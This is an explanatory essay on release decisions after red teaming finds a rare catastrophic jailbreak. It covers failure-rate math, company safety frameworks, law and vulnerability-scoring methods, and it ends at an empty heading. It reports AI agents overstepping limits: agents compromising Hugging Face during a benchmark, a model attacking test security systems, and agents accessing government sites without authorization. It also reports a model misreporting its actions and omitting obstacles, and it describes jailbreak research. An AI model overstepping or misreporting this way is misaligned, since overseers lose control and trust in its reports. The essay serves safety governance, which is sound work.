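# Deciding whether to release an AI model after red teaming finds a rare catastrophic failure

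## The decision and the three factors

Before releasing a new model, an AI company has testers try to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Most of the problems they find are minor or easy to fix. Occasionally they find that the model does something that could contribute to mass harm, but only once in thousands of tries. The company then has to decide whether to release it anyway, and there is no settled rule for doing so.

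Suppose a company is four days from launching a chatbot when one of its red-teamers finds a type of prompt that sometimes gets the model to give usable help with a mass-casualty attack. She tries prompts of this type 10,000 times. The model gives the help 4 times and otherwise refuses or produces nothing useful. The company expects the public to make 5,000 such tries a month after launch.

The failure rate per try, p, is therefore 4 in 10,000, or 0.0004, though four failures are too few to estimate it precisely. On most safety tests, a pass rate of 99.96 per cent would look excellent. Whether it is good enough here depends on how bad the failure is, how easily someone can use it, and how many people will be able to try.

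### Severity, exploitability and exposure

Severity is how much harm would follow if the failure happened and someone acted on it. It doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so help with a mass-casualty attack is as severe from a model with ten users as from one with a hundred million.

Exploitability is how easily someone can find the failure, trigger it and use it to cause harm. One of these steps can be easy while another is hard. A prompt may be very hard to discover but trivial to copy once somebody posts it on a forum, and someone with good instructions may still need a laboratory, money and months of practice. The failure rate also affects exploitability, since an attacker who needs 2,500 tries on average (1 divided by 0.0004) has more work to do than one who needs two.

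Exposure is how many people, tries and connected systems the release puts within reach of the failure. It includes the 5,000 monthly tries and any software the model can operate by itself. A model with access to a company's servers can do damage there that one confined to a chat window cannot.

Severity, exploitability and exposure can each be high while the other two are low. Suppose a model will help build a weapon, but only after a specialist has spent weeks on the prompt, and only twenty vetted testers have accounts. That failure is severe, but it is hard to exploit and few people have access to the model. A museum kiosk that swears at anyone who types one rude sentence is very easy to exploit, but it only startles a few visitors a day. If a chatbot with a hundred million users answers in the wrong language after one long, meaningless string of characters, exposure is enormous, but almost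 nobody will type the string, and doing so causes no harm.

Exploitability varies widely among real models, even when testers hold the harmful requests constant. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, which put the cost for those two above $14,200. FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques, so an attacker with better ones might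 pay less.

Developers have only recently begun to agree on how to grade such findings. In July 2026 Anthropic noted that companies and governments had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, in Tom's Hardware, the draft rates severity and likelihood separately. Severity covers what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, and across how many kinds of attack. Likelihood covers how easy the jailbreak is to discover and deploy. Because the scale rates jailbreaks rather than launches, it has no separate score for exposure, and a company would have to add one.

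### Induced and spontaneous failures

The failure in the example is induced, meaning that someone deliberately causes it, whereas a spontaneous failure occurs in ordinary use without anyone seeking it. OpenAI prepared for both before it released its GPT-6 Astra model. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one route to harm through malicious users and another through unauthorized actions by the model, which don't require a malicious user. The Frontier Model Forum found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that some other developers' safety policies similarly distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards.

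An incident at OpenAI in 2026 was of the spontaneous kind. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, while working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Nobody had intended an attack on Hugging Face. It happened as the agents tried to complete a task, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

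A spontaneous failure has no attacker whose skill and patience can be measured, so the developer estimates how often the triggering situation comes up instead. For example, an office agent might sometimes delete files it should keep, but only when the disk is full and the user's instructions are vague. If that combination arises in 1 session in 10,000, and the agent then deletes the files 1 time in 20, the failure occurs once in 200,000 sessions. Ten million sessions a month would produce about 50 failures, all affecting people who did nothing unusual.

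Testing usually measures only how often a model fails once it is in a position to do so (the 1 in 20). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not normal production use. The tests don't measure how often a customer's work would put an agent in a comparable position, so somebody has to estimate that from records of real use.

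### Why a model fails on one try and not the next

Ordinary software that fails on an input will generally fail on it again, but a language model may not, because its text is produced partly at random. A model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text before the next step.

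So one prompt can lead to many different answers. Say that a dangerous request nearly always produces an opening that leads into a refusal, and that some other opening has a probability of a few in ten thousand. Once in a few thousand runs the draw will land on that other opening, and everything after it will follow from a beginning that was not a refusal. (A developer can switch the randomness off and always take the likeliest token, but users can still vary the wording of the prompt, which changes the probabilities.)

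*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how often the behaviour appears. The paper reports that many prompts have an elicitation probability below 1 in 100 but not zero. Some of these were jailbreak attempts that the model refused nearly every time, so a tester who sampled only one answer would have dismissed them.

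Small probabilities add up over many tries. If one try produces the failure with probability p, it passes off safely with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent tries all pass off safely is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person tries the prompt from the example 1,000 times and p is 0.0004, the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.9996^1000, or about 0.33, of getting the help at least once. Multiplying 1,000 by 0.0004 gives 0.4, the average number of failures per batch of 1,000 tries. The probability is lower than this average because some batches contain more than one failure.

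The formula assumes that every try has the same p and that no try affects another. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, which gives each prompt its own elicitation probability and replaces (1 − p)^n with the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The difference matters here because the example's 4 in 10,000 is an average over a type of prompt. It might come from thousands of wordings that are all equally unlikely to work, or from a few that work quite often among thousands that never work. In the second case, a person who finds a wording that works and keeps using it will need far fewer than 2,500 tries.

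OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests, safeguards and known risks, includes a measure based on the same idea. An automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. The attacker adapts its approach to the model's answers, which makes the test harder than sampling the same prompt repeatedly.

### What counts as catastrophic

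Company policy and the law set different thresholds for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The original version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), used the term "catastrophic risk" and gave the same order of economic damage, but put the human toll at only "many individuals." Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches the High capability level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

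OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it had not published a replacement by early December. It was still using the old levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry (system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

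California's threshold is much lower. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's release, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. CounselStack's copy of the codified version has the same figures.

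OpenAI has to apply both standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The California statute's figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths. The company adds that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it does. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California law but would fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's "severe harm". The law also covers a model that materially contributes to an attack without carrying it out, and usable help of the kind in the example could well qualify.

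Both definitions specify how bad an outcome has to be, but neither gives a failure rate below which a company may launch. OpenAI, though, commits to considering the scale and probability of harm together when it judges residual risk, the risk that remains after fixes and containment.

### The choices and the four views

The team in the example has five options:

- release the model on schedule, with the failure known and unrepaired
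- fix the failure and then release, for instance by retraining the model or by adding a classifier, a separate and smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them
- release to fewer people, such as vetted customers, or withhold the riskiest functions from everybody else
- delay the launch, to gather evidence or to work on a fix
- cancel it

A repair mainly reduces exploitability, and a narrower release mainly reduces exposure. Delay changes neither, but it gives the developer time to find out how large they are. None of the options makes the attack less severe, although a fix that removes the useful detail from the answers would reduce what an attacker gets.

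Developers have recently used several of these, sometimes together. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had early access to the model from 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the biological classifiers off, the model had refused only 2.1 per cent of requests on a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier pre-release versions had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new model refused every request with the classifiers off. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the gap was in a second layer of protection. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 17 November, 18 days after the warning. The hypothetical team has only four days, so a fix that needs new training would probably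 mean a delay.

Two days before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It also said it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions before anyone else.

People who agree on every number in the example can still choose different options from the list. Some think certain failures must block a release, however rare. Others would weigh severity against exploitability and exposure, and could accept even a grave failure if it were hard enough to exploit and few enough people could reach it. A third group counts only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, and gives little weight to help an attacker could get just as easily elsewhere. Still others would release the flawed model but contain the failure by limiting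 who can reach it, how often they can try and how far the harm can spread.

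## The view that some failures must block release however rare they are

People who hold this view think the company should not release the model in the tester's report, because it gave usable help with a mass-casualty attack. They would say the same whether it did so 4 or 400 times in 10,000, though they would allow a repaired version to be released later. Few of them would treat every failure this way. They keep a short list of outcomes that block a launch, written before anyone knows which model will produce one, and use ordinary judgement for lesser failures, such as a museum kiosk being rude to visitors.

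### Why set a bar in advance

Nobody can undo the harms on such a list. A company that ships a model with a minor fault can usually patch it and compensate the people it hurt, but neither step helps people who have died in an attack. OpenAI uses a similar test to choose which dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks. The severe harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Software companies are used to releasing a product, watching for problems and fixing them, but that approach is much harder to justify when the first problem may kill many people.

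Small risks also accumulate across releases. A team deciding on one release might tolerate a 1 per cent chance that it contributes to a mass-casualty attack. But if fifty releases across all developers each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such attack would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent.

The probability is also poorly known. Four failures in 10,000 tries are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 1,000. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between one tester with a few days and a crowd of attackers who have months and will share whatever works. OpenAI accepts a version of this point for its capability tests, treating any single round as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model, because techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

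A team with a launch date will tend to argue an uncertain estimate down. With 5,000 tries a month and a failure rate of 0.0004, the hypothetical company should expect two failures a month. One team member says half the tries will probably come from researchers and people who are only curious. Another expects a classifier to catch nine in ten of the harmful answers, and a third doubts that more than one recipient in ten could follow the instructions. These adjustments are all plausible, but nobody has measured any of them, and together they turn two failures a month into about one dangerous success every eight years. The team could just as easily find reasons to raise the estimate, but four days before a launch, few people look for them. A rule is harder to argue away if the company adopted it months earlier, when no particular product depended on it.

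Finally, the people at risk didn't agree to it. A chatbot's customers at least accept its terms of use, even if they don't read them closely, but a commuter killed in an attack that the chatbot assisted never agreed to anything. Lack of consent isn't enough on its own to justify blocking a release, since drivers and airlines also impose small risks on strangers. But governments set most of the limits for cars and aircraft, while AI companies still set many of their own. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for having outsiders set the limit on acceptable risk than for having the developer set it.

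### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind write the rule

A company can't write a rule for every prompt, so the large developers tie their rules to what a model can do. METR, an independent evaluator, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed among their shared features capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections.

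A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that would enable someone with only basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn how much the model could help an attacker who got past the refusals. The four successes in the example would therefore add little to the capability rating, but they matter in the next step, when OpenAI judges the safeguards.

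For that step, staff write a report listing how severe harm could occur, the protections against each possibility, the evidence that those protections work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a different kind of release. It tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the company's board can reverse the decision.

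The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI attaches no number to the phrase. It does describe how a team could meet the standard against malicious users. Every plausible known route to severe harm needs an adequate answer of at least one of these kinds:

- users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model
- monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale
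- the people who have access will not misuse it

The tester's prompt became a known route to the failure when she reported it. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would have to take that route into account but wouldn't have to eliminate it.

If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether its safeguards are still sufficient, which is weaker than an automatic halt. The advisory group can also fast-track a report when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, which would be the obvious option with four days to go.

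OpenAI comes closest to an absolute bar at the Critical level, where it committed in 2025 to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued its evaluations. The same month, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but a bar that a company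 can revise as a model approaches it is less fixed than the word "halt" suggests.

By November OpenAI had added safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that at each stage it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

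Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, likewise starts from capability levels. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before any model is broadly deployed. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". A serious failure found four days before launch would thus count as evidence against a safety case that the body had yet to approve or might have to reconsider. The body would decide whether one rare failure was enough to reject the case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticizes this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

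### Claude Opus 4 and the change in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic once had a stricter rule, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed a launch with standard safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the company's thresholds. A model that was too close needed stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Since October 2024 Anthropic had also required a positive case that a model was far enough away, so an inconclusive test counted against using the standard safeguards.

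Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out. It therefore launched the model with the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic was able to respond to the uncertainty by adding protection instead of delaying the launch, largely because it had been building that protection for months. In October 2024 it had described plans for access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring for subtler misuse, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. A team that first learns of a problem four days before launch may have nothing comparable ready, and would then have to delay under the same rule.

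Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Its explanation, in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people having unguarded access to a model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That reasoning may well be sound, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a late revision is sound or just convenient, and avoiding that doubt is much of the reason for setting a standard in advance.

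In February 2026, Anthropic reported that as models improved, it was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that one had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, but the reason it gave was that a developer pausing alone could let the least careful companies set the pace.

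Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, replaces a fixed list of safeguards with a call for a "strong argument." For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably include a strong case that attackers can't reliably and sustainably get past the safeguards with jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as robust as ASL-3 and expects to meet the recommendation, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. A prompt that works once in 2,500 tries is arguably not a reliable jailbreak, so the strong argument might still hold despite the hypothetical finding. The argument would fail if all four successes came from one wording that worked half the time.

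Anthropic now commits to delaying a launch only in certain situations involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Those situations depend on how far ahead Anthropic is or how careful its competitors are. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" a pause. A failing safeguard does not automatically trigger a halt. If the company's protections depart noticeably from what it has described, it must track and report the change, generally in its next Risk Report (published every three to six months). It should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. The chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether to go ahead, and the report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

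Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, which will make future commitments harder to trust. He also credits the company with admitting the change openly and in advance. His complaint points to a weakness in any bar that a company sets for itself. The company has the most reason to change the bar when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when the bar is most useful.

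### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* calls this a rare instance of a major developer cancelling a release for safety reasons.

GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within its instructions and at reporting what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately in OpenAI's tests. Mother Jones adds that it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about the steps it had and hadn't taken.

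Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with the user, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between keeping an agent within scope and "avoiding laziness", the industry's term for giving up or taking shortcuts on hard tasks. An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that learns to keep going may also exceed limits the user has set. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Jain said the company needed to find "the right line" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, ITPro reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

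This was a measured regression in behaviour rather than a single rare failure. OpenAI had found that the new model behaved worse than the old one in routine agent work, without anyone attacking it. The case shows that a leading developer will cancel a planned launch because of how a model behaves in tests, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a prompt that triggers a failure 4 times in 10,000. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since an agent that oversteps and then misreports its work is a poor product as well as a risk. The company was under heavy pressure too, having paused training of its most advanced models the week before because its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, as NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

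It is also unclear how fixed OpenAI's standard was. Jain's statement gave no failure rates or passing mark. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI apparently tolerates some regression on that measure if the overall results are good enough, which is closer to weighing results against each other than to applying a fixed limit.

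Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. He argues that a firm should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute made much the same argument to the BBC, and wanted independent, government-approved regulators to monitor and verify safety.

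### If every model can be jailbroken

The main objection to the view is that no model resists every jailbreak, so a ban on releasing any model with a known catastrophic failure would stop all releases. Published figures support the premise. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra with other safeguards, although the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Most of these requests are presumably far less grave than requests for help with a mass-casualty attack, but it would be surprising if the model always refused the gravest requests while sometimes failing to refuse others.

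Developers also pay people to find more failures. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic ran bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026 and built an automated system meant to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters could together. A company that searches this hard should expect to know of some failures whenever it releases a model.

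A literal ban would also reward companies for testing less. If a model fails at a rate of 0.0004 per try, a tester who makes 10,000 tries has about a 98 per cent chance of seeing the failure, while one who stops after 100 has about a 4 per cent chance. The ban would therefore delay the careful company's release but not the careless company's, even if their models were the same.

Defenders of a fixed bar reply that it applies to the safeguards as a whole, not to a single finding. A classifier may still catch a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, and an account that sends thousands of such prompts should attract attention long before it succeeds. OpenAI's framework already relies on a similar assumption. It lists the time the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak as one piece of evidence that monitoring works, which would be an odd measure if one jailbreak were enough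 to block a release.

In the example, it matters whether the tester was attacking the model alone or the complete product. If the outer protections were switched off, she got past only one layer. Suppose a classifier outside the model misses 1 harmful answer in 100. The chance that a try gets past both layers is then 0.0004 × 0.01, or 4 in a million, and 5,000 tries a month would produce a success about once in four years. That calculation assumes the two layers fail independently. They may not, because a wording that disguises the request from the model may also disguise it from the classifier. The company has to run her prompts against the complete product to find out. If she was already using the complete product, she got past every layer, and the reply that other layers will catch the failure doesn't help.

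The reply answers the objection, but it means that a known catastrophic failure no longer always blocks release. A company may launch a model with one if the other protections are good enough. Judging that requires estimating how many attackers will try, how often they will get through and what harm would follow, and the people making these estimates still have a launch date to meet. An absolute bar on release was supposed to keep such unreliable estimates out of the decision.

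The view still differs from ordinary weighing because the developer must show before launch that the protections hold, and missing evidence counts against the launch. The product's benefits can't make up for that missing evidence. When OpenAI's advisory group judges safeguards, it considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, how well the protections work and the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's framework doesn't list the product's benefits among these factors. Anthropic's policy does include benefits in the decision, so it is further from a fixed bar.

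A company could also keep a narrow absolute rule, such as not launching while any reproducible prompt gets usable help with causing mass casualties through the full production safeguards. Defenders of such a rule accept that it would sometimes delay a launch over a failure no attacker would ever have found. Under this rule, the hypothetical team would use its four days to run the tester's prompts against the complete product. If any prompt got through, or the team ran out of time, the launch would wait.

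## The view that severity should be weighed against exploitability and exposure

People who hold this view think a release decision should depend on more than the tester's finding. They would consider how hard the prompt is to find and use, how many people could try it, and how bad the resulting attack would be, then weigh that risk against what the company loses by waiting. They might release a model with a grave failure if it were hard enough to exploit, but hold back a model with a milder failure that millions of people would encounter.

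### The case for weighing

No release is free of failures like this one. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the Resilient Cyber newsletter, reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the hypothetical team fixes the tester's prompt, other undiscovered ones will remain. An attacker can't learn from Vassilev's proof where those prompts are or how long the search will take, which is why advocates of weighing want to measure exploitability.

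Caution also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum holds that companies managing cyber risk must also weigh their models' benefits to defenders, since many of the same abilities serve attack and defence. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many probably harmless requests in order to catch more of the harmful ones. A classifier moved one user to an older model when he asked Fable 5 about jailbreaks while researching his Resilient Cyber article. Delaying a launch keeps the new model from everyone, whatever they want it for, and can leave people with weaker protection in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so delaying Astra would have kept customers on a model that refused less, though it was also less capable.

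Weighing severity against exploitability and exposure also helps engineers decide what to fix first. A red team may report dozens of findings in the week before a launch, more than the engineers can fix in time. If every finding that sounds catastrophic gets the same priority, they may spend the week on a failure nobody will ever trigger and release the model with one that is easier to trigger.

### Expected harm

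The weighing can be written as a multiplication:

expected harm = N × p × q × H

N is the number of tries in some period, p is the model's failure rate per try, q is the chance that a successful try leads to an attack, and H is the harm one such attack would do. Exposure mainly affects N, and severity is H. Exploitability includes both p and q, because an attacker has to get the model's help and then manage to use it.

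In the example, N × p comes to two successes a month, or 24 a year. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people. The remaining term, q, covers what happens after the model answers. To carry out an attack, the person has to want to hurt people, understand the instructions, get the materials, avoid mistakes and avoid the police. Most people who type such a prompt are probably testers, students or curious people.

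If 1 success in 1,000 leads to an attack, the chance of at least one attack in the first year is about 2.4 per cent, and the expected toll is 24 deaths a year. If 1 success in 100,000 does, the chance falls to about 0.024 per cent and the expected toll to one death roughly every four years. The model, the prompt and the number of users are the same in both calculations. Many people would refuse to launch on the first result, but many would accept the second.

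Another 100,000 runs would narrow the estimate of p considerably, and the company can count tries once the model is out. But more testing won't settle the matter, because there is no comparable source of data for q. Attacks of this kind are very rare, and nobody knows how many people have obtained usable help and then done nothing with it.

Exploitation is easier to forecast in software security. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features of the flaw along with feeds that record real attacks. Its builders can check their forecasts against what attackers did the following month. One hopes there will never be enough AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks to check forecasts of them in the same way.

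The company can instead work backwards from the risk it would accept. Suppose that is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to such an attack. With 24 successes a year, q would have to be below about 1 in 24,000. The team can then ask people who study terrorism and weapons whether that is a safe assumption or far too optimistic. They may be able to answer even if they would never offer their own estimate of q. If they can't, the company at least knows that its decision rests on a guess.

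Multiplying the terms also makes them look more independent than they are. If someone posts a wording that works, more people will try it and each try will be more likely to succeed. Ten times as many tries at ten times the failure rate would give 200 successes a month instead of two. A team that estimates N and p from conditions before the posting will miss this increase. The formula also makes the moral assumption that a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is as bad as one certain death. Someone who thinks a single mass killing is worse than the same number of separate deaths can give H extra weight, but should choose the weight before seeing the result.

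### Older ways of rating a hazard

Engineers in other fields have had to rank dangers without knowing all the probabilities, and several of their methods have influenced those now proposed for AI.

Microsoft's DREAD, from the early 2000s, rated software threats on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In its common form, an assessor scored each out of ten and took the average. These factors cover most of what matters in the example, since reproducibility is close to the failure rate per try and affected users covers part of exposure. But averaging them can give a minor failure higher priority than a catastrophic one. An assessor might reasonably give the tester's prompt 10 for damage, 1 for reproducibility, 4 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and 3 for discoverability, which averages 5.6. The museum kiosk that swears at anyone who types a rude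 sentence might get 1, 10, 10, 3 and 10, which averages 6.8.

Microsoft had stopped using DREAD by about 2008, mainly because people gave the same threat different scores and then argued about them. Discoverability caused particular trouble because it lowered the ratings of obscure flaws, even though such flaws can become known within hours. Some teams therefore set it to the maximum every time.

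The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been the usual way to describe the severity of software flaws for nearly two decades. It separates exploitability (for example, whether an attacker can use the flaw over the internet or needs a password first) from impact (what the attacker can read, change or shut down). Readers can see whether a flaw scored highly because it is easy to exploit or because it does great damage, which they could not tell from DREAD's average.

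FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the current specification, scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay the same everywhere. Threat metrics change over time, for instance when attackers begin using the flaw, and environmental metrics describe the affected organization. If nobody fills in the threat and environmental metrics, the calculation uses their worst values. A company deciding whether to release a model could likewise assume total exposure until someone shows that it is smaller.

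Many organizations acted on the CVSS base score alone. According to Resilient Cyber, research published by the ACM, a computing society, found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular situation, such as the brakes engaging by themselves on a motorway. They rate the severity of the likely injuries from S0 to S3, the share of driving time spent in that situation (exposure) from E0 to E4, and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (controllability) from C0 to C3. Together the ratings give a safety level from A to D, or no special level. The worst combination (S3,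 E4 and C3) gives D, and lowering any one rating by one class gives C. The level determines how rigorously the company must design and test the part.

Exposure has a narrower meaning in ISO 26262 than in an AI release. It covers how often the dangerous situation arises, like the 1 in 10,000 sessions in which the office agent encounters a full disk and vague instructions, but not how many cars the company sells. Controllability has no direct counterpart among severity, exploitability and exposure, but it's useful for assessing spontaneous failures. A user has a chance to stop an agent that asks before deleting files, but not one that deletes them and empties the backup.

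Unlike the expected-harm formula, the standard's rating assumes that the malfunction happens, so engineers can't lower the rating by arguing that it is unlikely. The more dangerous the malfunction would be, the rarer they have to make it. Applying this approach to the tester's prompt would mean agreeing on a maximum failure rate for help with mass-casualty attacks before checking whether 0.0004 was below it.

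Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced in 2019, uses a decision tree instead of a score. The version for organizations that install patches branches on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is (small, controlled or open), whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much it would harm people and the organization's work. Each path ends in an action: defer the patch, install it on the normal schedule, install it sooner, or install it immediately. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced federal patching rules based on CVSS with ones based on SSVC.

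For the hypothetical launch, the answers would be that a working demonstration exists but no attacks are known, exposure is open, a script could run the prompt thousands of times, and the impact would be very high. If the company released the model only to vetted customers, exposure would be controlled, and the tree might lead to a different action. Anyone who disagreed with the outcome could point to the answer they disputed, which is harder to do with a single score of 5.6.

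### Two scales for AI jailbreaks

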